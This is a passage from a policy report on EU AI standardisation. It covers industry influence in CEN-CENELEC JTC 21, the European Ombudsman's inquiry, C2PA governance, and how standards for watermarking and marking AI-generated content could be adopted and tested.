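Experts in JTC 21's working groups draft the standards by consensus and speak for themselves or their employers. National delegations take the strategic decisions, and national standards bodies vote on the drafts. A committee in each country sets its delegation's position, and a company can join the committee in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw experts from different countries who worked for the same company defend each other's comments.

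Industry is heavily represented in the national committees that publish their membership. In France, it has more than half of the seats, while civil society has 4%. In the Netherlands, it has 30 of 52 seats. In the United Kingdom, which still takes part in CEN and CENELEC, two of 89 members came from civil society.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the position agreed in their country, so they could not simply vote for Microsoft's interests, but they probably had more say than most in shaping it. Microsoft also hosted a JTC 21 meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November, though the venue matters much less than the delegations. When the Dublin meeting was criticised, the Commission replied that the national body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the next meeting.

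Companies with many seats did not always get the text they wanted. According to an expert who worked on both the European and international standards, large technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the editor of JTC 21's quality management project. JTC 21 wrote its own standard instead, EN 18286, but the dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year. Some people told Corporate Europe Observatory that such delays might be intentional, but the group presented no direct evidence.

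### What public funding buys

EU law gives four organisations a right to take part in standardisation on behalf of groups that are usually under-represented. The grants in the table are annual averages for all their standardisation work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment |
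| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the inclusiveness group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness group and joins several working groups |

None of the four can vote on a standard. SBS still has considerable influence because it leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and a working group's leader judges when its members have reached consensus. Civil society can also work through national delegations. ETUC reported that representatives of the non-profit SaferAI took part this way in JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, which had around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries.

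Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that consolidating feedback while attending the meetings was a full-time job. Another non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to documents had taken nine months. The four organisations also have no automatic right to join ISO and IEC committees, which produce some of the texts that JTC 21 uses.

A marking standard would also affect journalists, artists and people whose faces appear in deepfakes. None of the four organisations specifically represents these groups, though ANEC could cover some of their concerns as consumers. Bypassing the standards bodies might not fix this. ECOS (2025) argued that the EU should use alternatives only as a fallback, and only if they are inclusive.

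### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make sure consultants disclosed their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. Her office's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* said that the standards bodies would have to make both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights.

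In its reply of February 2026, the Commission said it held no official statistics on whom the experts represented. It said the 2024 ruling on public access did not cover draft standards and minutes, because a standard has no legal effect before it is cited. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that make AI systems.

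That is a good argument against excluding people with commercial interests, but a weak one against disclosing those interests, since a consultant could name her clients and still take part. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. They sell standards, and a list of experts' employers seems unlikely to reduce those sales.

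Anjinho was not fully satisfied either. In a letter of 30 April, published in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the EU courts had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission has to require more openness.

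In her decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it subjects their standards to meaningful review. She still encouraged the Commission to press these bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

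The decision covers only the Commission's conduct, because the Ombudsman has no authority over private bodies such as CEN. It does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, and its suggestions are not binding. People who want to know who wrote a marking standard will still have to search LinkedIn unless CEN and CENELEC change their practice.

### How C2PA makes decisions

C2PA's leading members are easier to identify. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic formed its first steering committee. In May 2024, C2PA announced that OpenAI was joining, and its list of members also included Google, Publicis Groupe and Sony, but not Arm (C2PA, 2024). C2PA announced the addition of Meta and Amazon that September, and of TikTok in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026).

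C2PA operates under the Joint Development Foundation, which hosts specification projects. The foundation's standard charter sets C2PA's rules. Each steering member appoints one person to the steering committee, which governs the project. General members can join every working group but have no seat on the committee. Steering and general members must join the Linux Foundation and pay a sponsorship fee. Contributors can join only the working groups that the steering committee opens to them, and they cannot take part in decisions that require a three-quarters vote.

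The steering committee tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a decision needs the votes of three-quarters of the members that attended at least two of the last four meetings. If the twelve organisations named since 2024 all still belong and attend regularly, nine votes are enough, so the BBC, Publicis and Truepic together could not block a decision that the other nine supported.

In C2PA, a company and its subsidiaries share one vote, however many people they send. That is a stricter limit on large companies than in JTC 21, where they can seek influence through several national delegations. But C2PA has no national bodies to outvote the companies, and no seats reserved for consumers or workers. Its finished specification is free to read, but members may not disclose internal discussions without approval.

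The charter also holds members that leave to their patent licensing commitments for technology that was in a draft 45 days before their departure. This makes it harder for a company to get its patented method into the specification and then leave to demand royalties. Working groups can choose from several patent licences offered by the foundation. A European committee should confirm that the one C2PA uses is royalty-free, because developers who give their software away cannot pay a fee for each copy.

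### From a consortium to a European standard

C2PA's specification could become a European standard in four stages:

1. C2PA's members agree on a version.
2. An ISO committee turns it into an international standard. The Joint Development Foundation can submit some finished specifications directly to a vote in the joint ISO/IEC committee on information technology. Content Credentials took the ordinary route, through the ISO subcommittee that also maintains the PDF standard.
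3. CEN adopts the ISO text. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, CEN and ISO can develop a standard together and vote on it in parallel, or CEN can adopt one that ISO has already published. CENELEC has a similar agreement with IEC.
4. The Commission assesses the European standard if it requested one, and decides whether to cite it.

Different groups have power at each stage. Member companies make the decisions in C2PA. In ISO, each participating country has one vote, including China and the United States. Neither of those two countries has a vote in CEN, where a country's population affects the weight of its vote.

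Later committees can change C2PA's text, but this becomes harder once companies have built products around it. If CEN made the optional time-stamp compulsory, camera and software makers that had left it out would object. ISO's patent policy also lets patent holders charge royalties on reasonable terms, so anything an ISO committee adds might cost more to use than C2PA's original text.

CEN and CENELEC often adopt international standards. Their agreements with ISO and IEC give priority to international work if it meets European needs. Corporate Europe Observatory cites figures from December 2023 showing that 35% of CEN's standards were adopted from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's from IEC. More than a third of JTC 21's projects were very similar to ISO/IEC standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found an editor for seven of those ISO/IEC standards, and company employees edited six of them.

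CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard even if it does not meet the AI Act's requirements. ETUC reported that in November 2025 they opened an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001, even though it does not cover all the Act's quality management requirements. An ISO standard on Content Credentials could likewise become a European standard without the Commission assessing whether it suits Article 50(2).

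The consumer organisation BEUC proposed in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the Commission be able to specify in each request whether standards are drafted only in the European system or together with ISO and IEC. European-only drafting would make sense for watermark tests, since acceptable error rates depend partly on European law. A purely European format for signed metadata would be a mistake, because pictures are shared across borders and platforms elsewhere might not read it.

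### The trust list, the detector and the laboratory

Private organisations could still control some choices after a standard is finished. C2PA controls its own trust list, for example, so a French camera start-up would depend on C2PA accepting the issuer of its certificate. The charter lets members appeal against steering committee decisions, but the chairperson and the committee itself consider the appeal.

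A European standard could reduce this dependence by also recognising the EU's existing lists of approved providers of electronic signatures and seals. More lists would give dishonest signers more chances to be approved, so the standard would also need common rules for removing dishonest signers.

Google has gained influence over watermarking standards without going through a committee, because OpenAI and Anthropic both use its SynthID technology. If more providers adopt it, a committee may find it difficult to write a test that SynthID fails. Providers also hold the secret keys, so they can decide how outsiders test a mark unless a standard requires access for independent laboratories.

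Laboratories earn money from testing, so they may prefer longer and more frequent tests, while providers benefit from tests that their products easily pass. Corporate Europe Observatory counted two people from DEKRA, a German testing company. Ernst & Young, a consultancy represented in JTC 21, had previously assessed draft standards for the Commission, but the Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess those on AI. A marking standard would need a similar separation, so that nobody who sells a watermark chooses the secret files used to test it.

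### Gains and costs for different groups

| Group | Likely gain | Likely cost or risk | Known channel of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI providers | One accepted test, perhaps based on their own methods | Less freedom to design tests and report favourable results | JTC 21, national committees and C2PA |
| Camera and software makers | More demand for products that create and preserve signed records | Certificates, secure keys and conformance tests | Adobe and Sony help to govern C2PA |
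| Marking start-ups | Results that customers can compare with those of larger rivals | Loss of customers if the standard names another company's method | Truepic helps to govern C2PA; SBS speaks for small firms |
| Open-source developers | Public specifications and shared tests | Patents, certificate fees and secret keys | Working groups, but no EU-funded body of their own |
| News media | Faster checks on pictures from unknown sources | Doubt about genuine photographs that have no signature | The BBC helps to govern C2PA |
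| Small firms | Ready-made evidence for authorities | Testing costs that do not shrink with turnover | SBS and national committees |

The wording of a single clause could decide which companies benefit. If the clause names a particular watermark, a start-up has to buy a licence or leave the market, whereas if it requires only that a watermark remain detectable after an image is cropped by a specified amount, the start-up can compete by building a better one. A performance test of this kind is therefore fairer, although it is harder to write.

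Camera makers can gain from Article 50 even though it does not require them to mark photographs. Proof that a photograph came from a camera becomes more valuable as generated pictures become more common. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members* describes a Sony camcorder with C2PA support for video and a Sony service that lets news organisations share links to information about a picture's origin. A freelance photographer with an older camera would have no such proof, and editors might come to trust her pictures less.

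Open-source developers cannot protect a watermark by spending more money, because anyone can read a secret key in public code or delete the step that adds the watermark. A test that requires a secret key could exclude these developers, but exempting them would leave many generated pictures unmarked.

Small firms would find testing expensive. If a full laboratory test cost €50,000, that would be 5% of annual turnover for a firm with a turnover of €1 million, but only 0.0025% for a company with €2 billion. The small firm could instead buy a mark that somebody else has already tested, but it would depend on a supplier that might also be a competitor.

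### Rules from China and California

Companies often sell the same generator worldwide, so foreign laws can also influence which marks they build into it. China's mandatory labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act was due to apply from January 2026, but legislators delayed it to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply.

| Choice | EU, under the Code | China | California |
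|---|---|---|---|
| Content that needs a machine-readable mark | Audio, images, video and most longer text | Files containing generated content | Audio, images and video |
| Type of mark | Signed metadata and a watermark for most files | A metadata field, with watermarks encouraged | A hidden disclosure that is hard to remove, as far as feasible |
| Required information | That AI generated or manipulated the content | AI origin, the provider's name or code and a content number | Provider, system and version, time and a unique identifier |
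| Visible label on an image | No minimum size | Letters at least 5% of the image's shorter side | An option that large providers must offer users |

The metadata field China requires can conflict with C2PA's signature unless the provider writes the field before signing the file. Platforms in China must also add their own details when they distribute the content, which can break the match between the file and its signed record if their software does not support C2PA. A European standard could allow for such fields, but anything left outside the signature is easier to forge.

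California's law is more favourable to C2PA. From 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, and must not knowingly strip it. This gives C2PA another reason to seek recognition from ISO. European users would benefit if platforms did the same worldwide, since the AI Act does not require platforms to preserve marks. They might lose that benefit if a European committee chose a different format.

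How much information the mark should contain is harder to decide. A company that wants one format everywhere will probably mark its European content with all the details California requires. These include a unique identifier, which need not name the user, but a provider that logs requests could link it to them. If a European standard allows providers to keep that link at all, it should therefore limit how long they may keep it.

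China's 5% rule also shows that a regulator can set a simple, measurable limit for labels, but a European committee would still have to test whether people notice a label of that size.

### Technical expertise and decisions about rights

The Commission defends industry's role mainly by arguing that somebody has to turn legal requirements into technical specifications, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. The evidence partly supports this. Commission officials found that JTC 21 did not have enough technical expertise, and the companies in C2PA wrote a more testable specification than the Code's independent experts did.

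Outsiders can still design good tests. Nemecek and colleagues could test the public version of SynthID-Text but lacked the information to extend their results to Claude. A committee therefore needs companies' data and access to their systems, but it does not need to give companies the largest say in what counts as a pass.

Critics doubt that standards bodies should decide questions of rights. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) wrote that these bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every step in a standard and its system could still cause harm.

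This objection is weak when applied to a file format but much stronger when applied to an error limit. A stricter limit on false positives protects students but lets more AI-written essays pass. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but they have no special authority to decide how many students a detector may wrongly accuse.

JTC 21 has handled such questions better than its critics feared, but it needed outside oversight. International AI standards used a definition of risk that, according to one expert, would have let companies weigh profit against human rights. Nobody challenged it at ISO and IEC until experts had to apply it to the AI Act in JTC 21. The European Commission then also rejected it. The Commission says that far more experts in law and fundamental rights take part in this work than in standards for other product laws.

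A marking standard might have fewer of these safeguards. If CEN adopted an ISO text or started a project without a request, the Commission would not have to assess the result before companies used it as evidence. Companies would also be freer to ignore the standard, because Article 40 does not provide a presumption of conformity for marking. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* argues that this presumption makes it impractical for most firms to ignore harmonised standards.

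The Commission could keep the decision about rights in public hands by setting the maximum false positive rate in its request for a marking standard. This would fit BEUC's demand that the law leave standards bodies little discretion. The committee would then choose the test files, alterations and statistical method. Companies would have to provide enough marked content and access to their detectors to show whether they could meet the limit. If the Commission relaxed the limit, it could publish its reasons.
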